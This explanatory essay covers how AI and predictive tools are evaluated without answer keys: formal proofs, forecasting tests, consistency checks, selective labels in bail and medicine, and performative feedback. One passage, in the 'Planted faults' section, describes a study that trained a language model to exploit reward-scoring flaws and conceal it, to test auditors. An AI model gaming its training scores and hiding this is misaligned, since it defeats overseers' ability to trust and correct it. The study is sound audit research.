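Writing mathematics in Lean can be laborious even where experts see no difficulty. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of proving that combining several fast computations with a few simple logical operations produces another fast computation. This is so obvious that the blog's earlier version of the proof didn't mention it, but it is very complicated to prove in Lean.

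If a formal proof assumes any step instead of proving it, the proved claim is weaker than the intended one. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days writing a paper's proofs in Lean. On the second day, the model found gaps in the original arguments that several AI reviews had missed, and it repaired them. But a comparison with the manuscript then showed that two parts of the main theorem in Lean still relied on assumptions the paper didn't make.

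Faulty claims are also common in tests that use Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. Its automatic checkers found 398 defects that a computer could prove, such as claims with counterexamples. Because the versions overlap and the checkers can't recognise every kind of fault, this count isn't an error rate.

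Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. Another problem had contradictory conditions, and because anything follows from a contradiction, a trivial proof was enough. Other claims were impossible to prove as written. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that defects could raise or lower a model's score.

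AI can help find such faults. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open conjectures. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that didn't match their intended meaning. Automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and when they succeed, it is usually because someone wrote the statement incorrectly.

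Writing the formal claim before anyone has a solution also helps, because a solver then can't adjust the claim to suit the proof. The collection already contained the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, when a counterexample appeared in July 2026, and a Lean proof confirmed that the counterexample disproves the collection's version.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Lean also lets evaluators compare AI models on problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe such a test from Epoch AI. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help or internet access. A separate program then checks that the model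 has proved exactly the required claim and added no assumptions.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. Astra's successes probably weren't luck, because counting further runs, it resolved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. Without those repeated successes, two against none would normally be weak evidence that one model is better.

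Each success is a new mathematical result that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Failures are harder to interpret, because a score of 0% at $300 per problem does not mean that the problems are beyond AI. Astra resolved three more of the conjectures with larger budgets and repeated attempts, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs from OpenAI.

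A model can also find a correct proof but reach its spending limit before it has written the proof in Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to an Erdős problem about distances between points. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on an advanced result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Company announcements cannot replace a fixed test because they list successes and usually leave out failures. OpenAI's October release included solutions to 372 major open problems, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out that the AI had solved less than 10% of the problems it was given.

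Some tests avoid Lean by asking for an object that a program can check, like the two factors of 8,051. Few research problems have this form, and the checking programs can be faulty too. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI removed two problems from an earlier test of this type because their checkers would not reliably recognise correct solutions. Such checkers also can't confirm that the required object doesn't exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in that test have no solution of the required form.

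A correct proof can still be poorly explained or fail to credit earlier work. The reviewers at First Proof also graded the AI systems on explanation and citation, and judged only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions to have adequate citations. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's own manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that other people still have to turn into understanding.

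### Contradictory answers

Many questions have answers that a computer can't check, but the answers to related questions still have to be consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for mistakes by asking related questions and comparing the answers. They tested AI on chess positions, forecasts and legal judgments. A chess program gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

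Suppose that on separate occasions a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a central bank will raise interest rates by June and a 30% chance that the bank will do so by December. Any rise by June is also a rise by December, so the second probability can't be lower than the first.

A trader could profit from this mistake whatever happens. The trader sells the forecaster a 40p ticket that pays £1 if rates rise by June, and buys a 30p ticket from the forecaster that pays £1 if they rise by December. This leaves the trader 10p ahead. If rates rise by June, the two payments cancel out. If they rise later in the year, the trader also receives £1. If they don't rise at all, neither ticket pays.

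The contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. The true probabilities might be 25% for June and 30% for December, in which case only the June forecast is wrong, or 40% and 55%, in which case only the December forecast is. Since the June probability can't exceed the December one, the two errors must add up to at least 10 percentage points, so at least one forecast is off by 5 points or more. An evaluator can establish this without waiting for June or knowing any economics.

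If the answers don't contradict each other, the evaluator learns much less. A forecaster that gives 50% for both June and December passes this check, and so does one that gives 1% for both. More checks would catch some lazy strategies, such as giving each of three candidates in an election a 50% chance of winning, which adds up to 150%. But a forecaster with a consistent but completely mistaken view of the world would pass every check of this kind.

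Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions between a model's forecasts by the profit a trader could make from them. AI forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to be more accurate, so consistency can help estimate which forecaster is better before the outcomes are known. The link might weaken if developers trained for consistency, because training could make a model's forecasts agree with one another without making any of them more accurate.

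### Questions of value

Contradictions are also useful where no outcome will ever show who was right, such as when someone asks an AI whether a public policy is worth its cost. Economists have a similar problem in stated-preference studies, which survey people on what they would pay for things that have no market price, such as cleaner rivers. They judge the responses partly by whether the answers change as economic theory predicts.

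Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied these tests to six AI models. They took a published survey about water quality and asked each model to advise a family of four on whether to vote for an improvement that would cost the family a yearly tax for five years. They varied the improvement, the region, the family's income and the tax, and collected 16,200 votes.

The models' support should fall as the tax rises. At an income of $75,000, when the tax reached $3,000 a year, support fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest models. But GPT-4o mini still recommended voting yes 87% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so every time.

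Haiku's constant yes could be consistent, because a family might value clean water at more than $3,000 a year. The stronger evidence against Haiku is that it gave median answers of $575 to $1,650 when asked directly for the most a family should pay. The family in that version had a higher income, so the constant yes and the lower limits can't both be good advice. Alexander and Kling note that they always listed "No" before "Yes", so a bias towards one position or word could explain some of the constant support.

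Another test compared the family's local river area with a region about 25 times larger that contained it. Improving the whole region includes improving the local area, so the regional improvement should be worth at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave the region a lower value in five of eight comparisons. Alexander and Kling treat this as a mistake rather than a matter of taste because the models were acting as advisers, and an adviser shouldn't recommend paying less for a policy that delivers more.

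Some predictions from economic theory are less firm. The theory also predicts that people will pay less for a river area that doesn't contain their home, and the models passed this test in all 33 comparisons. But a family that holidays on a distant river could reasonably value that river more. So failing such a test would be a reason to look more closely at a model's advice, but not proof of an error.

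The two newest models passed every theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score, but the amounts these models gave as worth paying were about four and six times the averages from the human survey. The survey isn't an answer key either, so the gap doesn't show whether the models or the respondents are right. Alexander and Kling conclude that passing the tests shows that answers are coherent, not that they are correct. They point out that a model could pass by always recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant rivers, without evaluating the policy. The models' training data may also have included economics literature describing the results these tests look for.

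### Waiting for events

Forecasting questions will eventually have answers, and nobody can have leaked them in advance. ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, asks AI models and people for the probabilities of future events. Some questions come from prediction markets, and the organisers generate others from regularly updated data such as economic statistics.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

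In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Those scores predate the models in the Erdős test, so they are a poor guide to how the latest models compare with people.

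A single outcome rarely shows that a forecast was wrong, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Telling two forecasters apart also takes many questions. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always answers 70% while another always answers 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by only 0.01 on average, while chance typically moves the difference on a single question by about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 questions before the average difference is twice as large as the typical effect of chance on that average. This assumes the outcomes are independent, and a hundred questions about the same election may contain little more information than a few.

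Evaluators who don't want to wait can test a model on events that took place after its training data ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak into such a test. A model that searches the web may find a page that someone has updated since the date shown on it. The choice of questions can also give answers away. If a test from 2025 includes a settled question about whether something will happen before 2040, the answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be known until 2040.

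Testing only on future events prevents these leaks, but a model that can see the current price on a prediction market can still score well by copying it. Its score will then mostly measure the skill of the market's traders. An evaluator can check for this by scoring the market price as a forecast and comparing the two scores. Evaluators also prefer questions that resolve within weeks or months, and a good score on those may not carry over to forecasts about the next decade.

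### Planted faults

An evaluator who can't wait for a natural answer key can create a small one by introducing a fault and recording where it is. Amazon's hidden claims with known answers worked like this, as did the errors that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend inserted into good responses to test an AI judge. The same method can test an audit of a whole AI system.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model learned to exploit known flaws in the automated scoring that developers use in training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

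The exercise shows that auditors can find a hidden objective of this sort with enough access. It is weaker evidence that the extra access is why teams succeeded, since only one team worked without it. Four investigations of a single model also can't establish how often audits succeed in general. And because the teams knew that the model had a hidden objective, the exercise didn't test whether they would have reported one in a normal model. To measure false alarms, an evaluator has to include systems without planted faults and not tell the auditors which ones they are.

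An evaluator can estimate how many errors an audit missed by planting enough errors beforehand and checking what share of them the reviewers find. Suppose someone plants 20 wrong answers in a large answer key, and reviewers find 15 of them (75%) along with 30 natural errors that were already there. If they also found 75% of the natural errors, there were 40 natural errors and 10 are still in the key. But if natural errors are harder to spot and the reviewers found only half of them, there were 60 and the key still contains 30.

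The value of testing with planted faults depends on whether they resemble natural ones. Planted faults are probably easier to find in many cases, because the person planting one usually has a clear description of it and may have trained the model on many examples of the same behaviour. A natural fault might have no single cause and appear only in rare situations. It might also come from a misunderstanding shared by the developers and the auditors, who can't deliberately plant a mistake they don't recognise.

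However, planted faults can be harder to find than real ones, as when Marks and colleagues trained their model to conceal its objective. Evaluators can make planted faults more realistic by copying ones that auditors have found in real systems, but this leaves out the kinds that no one has found. The result is clearest when an audit misses a planted fault that was meant to be easy to find, because this shows that the audit is unreliable even under favourable conditions.

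### What each method can establish

Suppose that a system has answered 1,000 questions of a kind that suits the method in each row of this table:

| Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|
| 100 answers have proofs that pass, and the formal claims say what was meant | At least 100 answers are correct, so accuracy is at least 10% |
| 80 pairs of answers contradict each other, and no answer is in more than one pair | At least 80 answers are wrong, so accuracy is at most 92% |
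| Outcomes arrive for 200 randomly chosen answers, and 140 are correct | Accuracy is about 70%, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points |
| Reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors | The reviewers find about 75% of errors like the planted ones |

Proof is the only one of these methods that can settle a particular answer in advance, but it doesn't settle the other 900. Counting contradictions gives a minimum number of errors, as long as the evaluator doesn't count the same wrong answer twice, but it can't show that any answer is correct. Planted errors measure the reviewers' accuracy, not the system's.

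Only the outcomes give an estimate of accuracy over all 1,000 answers, and the estimate is valid only if the 200 are a random sample. In forecasting tests the sample is seldom random, because the first outcomes available are for the questions that resolve soonest.

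## Outcomes that decisions hide or change

Most forecasting questions eventually get an answer, but many questions in bail, lending and medicine never do, because the decision that a prediction informs also determines which outcomes anyone can see. Decisions can also change the outcomes, so even a complete record can give a misleading score.

### What a detained defendant would have done

A bail decision determines whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Some courts use tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss the court date or commit a crime if released. To check such a tool, an evaluator needs to know what defendants did after release. But as *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) points out, this information exists only for defendants whom judges released, who aren't a random sample. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds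 that judges may require payment for release, and defendants who can't pay may stay in jail. Poverty as well as risk therefore affects whose outcomes are missing.

Suppose that judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants and police rearrest 120 of the 600 before trial. If the judges had released everyone, police might have rearrested none of the other 400, for an overall rate of 12% (120 of 1,000), or all of them, for a rate of 52% (520 of 1,000). The data are consistent with any rate from 12% to 52%. The 20% rate among released defendants applies to all 1,000 only if police would have rearrested the detained defendants at the same rate, which would mean that the judges were no better than chance at choosing whom to detain.

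The range for a tool's accuracy can be even wider. If the tool labels 300 of the defendants as high-risk, judges release only 100 of them, and police rearrest 45 of those released, an evaluator who uses only the released cases will report that 45% of the labels were right. The true share could be anything from 15% (45 of 300) to 82% (245 of 300), depending on how many of the 200 detained defendants would have been rearrested if released.

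### Narrowing the range

Some judges release more people than others, and some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose that a court divides the 1,000 defendants between two judges by lottery:

| | Defendants | Released | Rearrested | Possible rate if all had been released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient judge** | 500 | 400 | 88 | 17.6% to 37.6% |
| **Strict judge** | 500 | 200 | 32 | 6.4% to 66.4% |

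Because of the lottery, the two groups should have the same underlying rate, apart from chance. The lenient judge's range, which is half as wide as the original, therefore applies to all 1,000 defendants.

An evaluator can get a single figure by assuming that the trend between the judges continues. The strict judge released 40% of defendants, and police rearrested 16% of those released. The lenient judge released 80%, and police rearrested 22% of them. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives a rearrest rate of 25%. But no data show that the trend holds for the people whom even the lenient judge detained.

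*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which compares a tool with a judge without guessing what detained people would have done. The evaluator starts with the 400 people the lenient judge released, ranks them by the tool's risk scores, and removes the 200 riskiest, as if the tool had detained them. That leaves 200 releases out of 500, the same number as the strict judge made. If police rearrested 24 of these 200, the tool did better than the strict judge, whose releases led to 32 rearrests.

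Contraction assumes that the judges saw similar defendants and that the choice of judge affects rearrests only through the decision to release. If the lenient judge also orders closer supervision, the comparison is biased in the tool's favour. The method also can't test a tool that would release more people than the lenient judge did, or measure the benefit of releasing someone whom that judge detained.

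*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that studies comparing judges in this way found that algorithms could outperform some of them. One simulation suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. However, judges may have aims other than reducing overall crime, such as preventing violent crime.

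In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether bail judges correct an algorithm's mistakes by using information that the data leave out. When judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance.

Releasing some people by lottery requires fewer assumptions than comparing judges. Suppose the court releases 40 of the 400 people it would otherwise detain, and police rearrest 12 of them, or 30%. Applying this rate to all 400 gives 120 more rearrests and an overall rate of 24%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The evaluator has to assume only that people released by lottery behave as they would if the court released everyone. But some of the 40 might commit serious crimes. A bank can run such an experiment more easily because granting loans it would normally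 refuse mostly risks its own money.

Without a lottery or comparable judges, evaluators have to assume something about the people in jail. They often assume that detained people would behave like released people with the same recorded characteristics:

| | Defendants | Released | Rearrested | Expected rearrests if all had been released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No earlier conviction** | 500 | 400 | 40 (10%) | 50 |
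| **Earlier conviction** | 500 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 200 |

This gives 250 rearrests in 1,000, or 25%. The estimate assumes that outcomes are what statisticians call "missing at random" given the recorded facts. The assumption fails if judges react to something outside the record, such as a threat the defendant made in court. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every type of defendant has some chance of release. If judges saw more than the data contain, it gives only a range of possible answers.

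Some types of defendant may have no chance of release, for instance because the law denies them bail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling in the missing outcomes with the experts' predictions. If judges consistently detain a certain type of defendant, the evaluator records the outcome the judges evidently expected. This is reasonable if the judges agree because the danger is obvious, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the recorded outcomes will reflect it and a tool with the same prejudice will score well.

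### Patients who never get the confirming test

In medicine, the problem arises when only patients with a positive result get the test that would settle the diagnosis. Suppose an AI tool screens 1,000 people, 100 of them ill. It flags 80 of the ill people and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. If the hospital biopsies only the 170 flagged people, it learns that 47% of the flags were right. But it doesn't learn how many ill people the tool missed, so as far as it can tell, sensitivity could be anything from 9%, if all 830 unflagged people are ill, to 100%, if none are.

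Hospitals often test a few of the unflagged patients too, which statisticians call partial verification. If the hospital biopsies a random 83 of the 830, it should find about 2 ill people and 81 healthy ones. Counting only patients with biopsies, the tool flagged 80 of 82 ill people, an apparent sensitivity of 98%, and cleared only 81 of 171 healthy people, an apparent specificity of 47%. To correct this, the evaluator counts each of the 83 patients ten times, because each represents ten unflagged people. That gives 20 missed cases and 810 correctly cleared people, which recovers the true sensitivity and specificity.

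The correction works only if the cleared patients who get tested are chosen at random. Doctors usually order further tests for patients who are in pain or look unwell, even if the tool cleared them. The correction would then replace an overestimate of the tool's sensitivity with an underestimate. If this selection meant that 6 of the 83 were ill, counting each of them ten times would give 60 missed cases instead of 20 and reduce the estimated sensitivity to 57%.

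### Labels that record something else

Even if a court released every defendant, it would learn only how many of them the police rearrested. Rearrest is a proxy label for reoffending, and it also depends on how the police work. Suppose that 30% of released defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and that police catch 60% of the reoffenders in one and 30% in the other. The rearrest rates are then 18% and 9%, so defendants in the first neighbourhood appear twice as likely to reoffend.

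A larger sample doesn't help, because more data reduces errors due to chance but not errors that all point the same way. With 1,000 people from each neighbourhood, the measured rates will usually fall within about 2 points of 18% and 9%. With a million, they will be almost exactly 18% and 9%, and the false difference will look more certain. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups comes from biased labels or is real. It suggests comparing several proxies or examining some of the records in more detail.

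Giving the model more information about each person can make it worse at predicting the true outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the widely held view that useless information does no harm because the model will give it no weight. In the example above, a model given data on where people live will predict rearrest better and reoffending worse than a model without that data. An evaluator who scores both models against rearrests will therefore choose the one that is worse at predicting reoffending.

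Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It scored patients by their predicted cost, as a proxy for how much care they needed. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that correcting this bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. More years of spending records would have made the cost predictions more accurate without removing the bias.

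### A correct warning scored as a false alarm

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) separates tasks in which a decision can affect the outcome from tasks in which it can't. Removing a comment doesn't change how toxic it is, but the treatment that follows a prediction may affect whether a patient has a heart attack.

Suppose that a tool warns doctors about 100 of 1,000 patients, and that without treatment 80 of those 100 would have a medical crisis. The doctors treat all 100 and prevent 60 crises. The tool gives the same warnings in both columns of this table:

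| | Doctors ignore the warnings | Doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then a crisis | 80 | 20 |
| Warning, no crisis | 20 | 80 |
| No warning, then a crisis | 20 | 20 |
| No warning, no crisis | 880 | 880 |
| Share of warnings that came true | 80% | 20% |
| Share of crises the tool warned about | 80% | 50% |

The tool's scores fall sharply because it prevented crises. If a manager withdrew it for raising too many false alarms, 60 more patients would have a crisis. *Performative paternalism* describes the same problem with COVID-19 forecasts. If a model predicted a shortage of critical-care beds and people kept their distance as a result, the forecast would appear to have exaggerated the danger.

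A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem for patients in a coma. If doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct. Suppose doctors do this for 100 patients, of whom 10 would have recovered. The record will show 100 correct predictions, so nobody can learn from the 10 mistakes.

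The record is uninformative even about the other 90. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. In the second case, a patient who would have died anyway dies sooner because doctors withdraw treatment, and nobody can tell this patient from one who would have lived with treatment.

Such a rule can also outlast the facts that justified it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model puts stem-cell transplant patients below that threshold, so they don't get ECMO, and their survival rate may fall further. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's data won't show the improvement, because none of them receive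 the treatment.

### Retraining and stable points

Developers usually respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on recent data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines where this leads when predictions are performative, meaning that they affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

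Suppose an applicant's chance of default is 10% plus half the chance the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 10%, 15% of applicants default. The bank retrains its model on this result and predicts 15%, and then 17.5% default. Further retraining brings the prediction closer to 20%, the level at which the predicted and actual default rates match.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, and define it by

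θ\* = arg min_θ E_{*Z* ~ *D*(θ\*)} [ℓ(*Z*; θ)].

Here θ stands for a model's settings, *D*(θ\*) for the cases and outcomes that arise when people act on the stable model's predictions, and ℓ for the penalty for a wrong prediction. The equation means that no other model has a lower average penalty on those cases and outcomes, so retraining on them produces the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable point if the penalty has a suitable shape and small changes in the model affect the population only slightly. Otherwise, retraining can fail to settle. For example, if each extra percentage point of predicted risk raised the bank's default rate by more than a percentage point, retraining would keep raising the predictions.

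*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops the assumption about how people respond. It covers learning methods that do about as well in the long run as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. Any such method approaches a stable state, though that state may be a random mixture of models rather than a single one.

A stable model can still be worse than an unstable one. If the bank predicted a 0% chance of default for everyone, 10% of applicants would default, compared with 20% at the stable point. The Brier score would also be better, at 0.10 instead of 0.16, even though the 0% prediction would be 10 points too low and the stable prediction matches the default rate exactly. The stable model would pass an audit that only compared predictions with default rates, and the audit would not reveal that the bank's own interest rates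 had caused half of the defaults.

The bank also sees repayments only from people it lends to. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can go badly wrong as a result. In its example, everyone would repay, but the model accepts only the 10% of applicants who have a certain trait. The model is so simple that it can raise its estimate for people with the trait only by lowering it for everyone else. Every loan is repaid, so retraining pushes the estimate for people with the trait as high as possible. The bank never lends to the other 90%, so it never finds out that they would repay too. This happens even though the model's predictions don't affect anyone's behaviour.

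Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles the bail calculation. For each rejected applicant, the bank uses a range of possible repayment probabilities and trains the model against a worst case within that range. They prove that this limits how far each retrained model can be from the one that complete data would give, and that a narrower range lowers the limit. In a lending simulation, the method did nearly as well as retraining with every outcome visible. A bank that knows nothing about rejected applicants has to use a range from 0% to 100%, so it still needs outside information or some experimental loans.

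### Accurate predictions that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, showed that a tool can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good prediction. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

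Some invented numbers show the effect on accuracy. Suppose that there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and the hospital used to treat them all:

| | Survived when everyone got radiotherapy | Survived when the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

AUC here measures how well the model ranks survivors above patients who died. It rises because using the model has widened the gap between the groups, causing 20 additional deaths. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects.

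Whether a rise in AUC is good or bad news depends on what doctors did before and whom they treat now:

| Doctors now treat | Before the tool, they treated | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
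| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

These results are mathematical and use no patient data. They assume that the model relies on a single yes-or-no characteristic, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Few hospitals meet these assumptions, so the table is a poor guide to whether a particular tool works. But it refutes the general rule that a tool that stays accurate must be safe.

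Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Checking it would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts 40% survival for a group of patients but only 20% of them now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a tool that was calibrated before doctors used it can stay calibrated only if it changes no one's treatment or the changes have no effect. A useful tool should therefore lose its calibration. An evaluator who sees a tool lose calibration still has to find out whether patients are doing better or worse, and whether the tool is the reason, since drift from outside causes can also make a tool lose calibration.

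### Patrols and searches

Police find more crime where they look for it. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but past records show 80 incidents in one and 20 in the other because police patrolled the first more. A tool that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send 80% of them to the first district, where they will find about 80% of the new incidents. The new data will appear to confirm the prediction and will not correct the original imbalance.

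*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses this process mathematically. In its model, a district with even slightly more crime eventually receives nearly all the patrols. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but don't eliminate it. The paper's remedy is to give an incident less weight the more likely police were to patrol the place where they found it. In the example above, dividing 80 by 0.8 and 20 by 0.2 gives 100 for each district, so the tool would estimate equal crime rates. The remedy requires some patrols in every district and a record of how the tool assigned them.

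Bias in the data can also make a model favour the group that police treated more harshly, as *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) shows. Police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search the person. Suppose that they search one group on slight suspicion and find contraband in 10% of searches, but search another group only on strong suspicion and find it in 30%. A model trained on these searches may predict that the first group carries contraband less often. The patrol tool's bias is in the opposite direction because it learns from the number of incidents, which grows with police attention, while this model learns from the share of searches that find contraband, which falls as police search on weaker suspicion. An auditor needs to know how people collected the data to predict even the direction of the bias.

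### Leaving a group without the system

Measuring a tool's effect on outcomes requires knowing what happens without it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the theory of stable points has no such baseline, since it compares models only with one another. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a tool provides a baseline, but van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other policies may have changed at the same time. They recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or other caregivers get the tool, then compare patients' outcomes between the two groups.

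The ethical objection to a trial is that patients in the comparison group lose out if the tool works. Suppose a tool would reduce deaths from 10% to 8%. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, so about 64 patients in the comparison group would die who would have lived with the tool. But nobody knows beforehand whether the tool works, and if it resembled the one in the radiotherapy example, the comparison group would be better off. A trial is therefore easiest to justify while experts are unsure, and it should have rules for stopping early if the answer becomes clear.

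A lottery is harder to justify for bail, because the people released could harm others who never agreed to take part. Using a lottery to detain people a judge would have released is worse, since they would lose their liberty for the sake of data. A court could limit a release lottery to borderline defendants, whom some judges would release anyway, but it would then learn nothing about the defendants whom every judge detains.

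A doctor who uses the tool for some patients may apply what they learned from it to the others, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect. Assigning whole clinics to one group or the other reduces this problem but requires many more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. The formula that reduced nine AI judges to about two independent votes also applies here. If outcomes within a clinic have a correlation of 0.05, 2,000 patients at 20 clinics provide about as much information as 340 independent patients.

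Sometimes a comparison group exists without a planned experiment. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges may have felt less open to blame if a released defendant committed a crime. A tool can thus change who goes free by shielding judges from blame as well as by informing them, and a test on old cases wouldn't reveal this.

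An organisation that can't introduce a tool everywhere at once can choose by lottery which sites get it first and use the others for comparison while they wait. This is usually easier to defend than withholding the tool permanently, but the comparison ends when the last site adopts it. If the organisation later removes the tool from a few sites to measure its effect again, the staff there may have lost some of the skills they had before it arrived.

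## Detecting drift when correct answers are late or missing

A hospital that keeps a tool out of some clinics can measure the tool's effect, but only after the patients' outcomes are known. In the meantime, the patients may change and the tool may become less accurate. Evaluators therefore try to detect drift from the inputs and the system's outputs, which they already have. Basic probability theory shows which kinds of drift can be detected this way and which can't.

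### Two ways to write one distribution

Let X be the input, such as a mammogram, and Y the correct answer, such as whether the woman has cancer. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and answer. There are two ways to write it as a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is the mix of images, and P(Y|X) is the chance of cancer given a particular image. P(Y) is how common cancer is, and P(X|Y) is the mix of images among women with cancer and among women without it.

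In input shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, whether or not P(X) changes.

These definitions overlap, because label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too. Rearranging the two products gives Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y) / P(X). If cancer becomes more common, the same faint shadow on an X-ray is more likely to be cancer. But for a yes-or-no answer, the new prevalence alone determines the whole change, which makes label shift much easier to correct for than other changes in P(Y|X).

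### Recovering the prevalence from the flags

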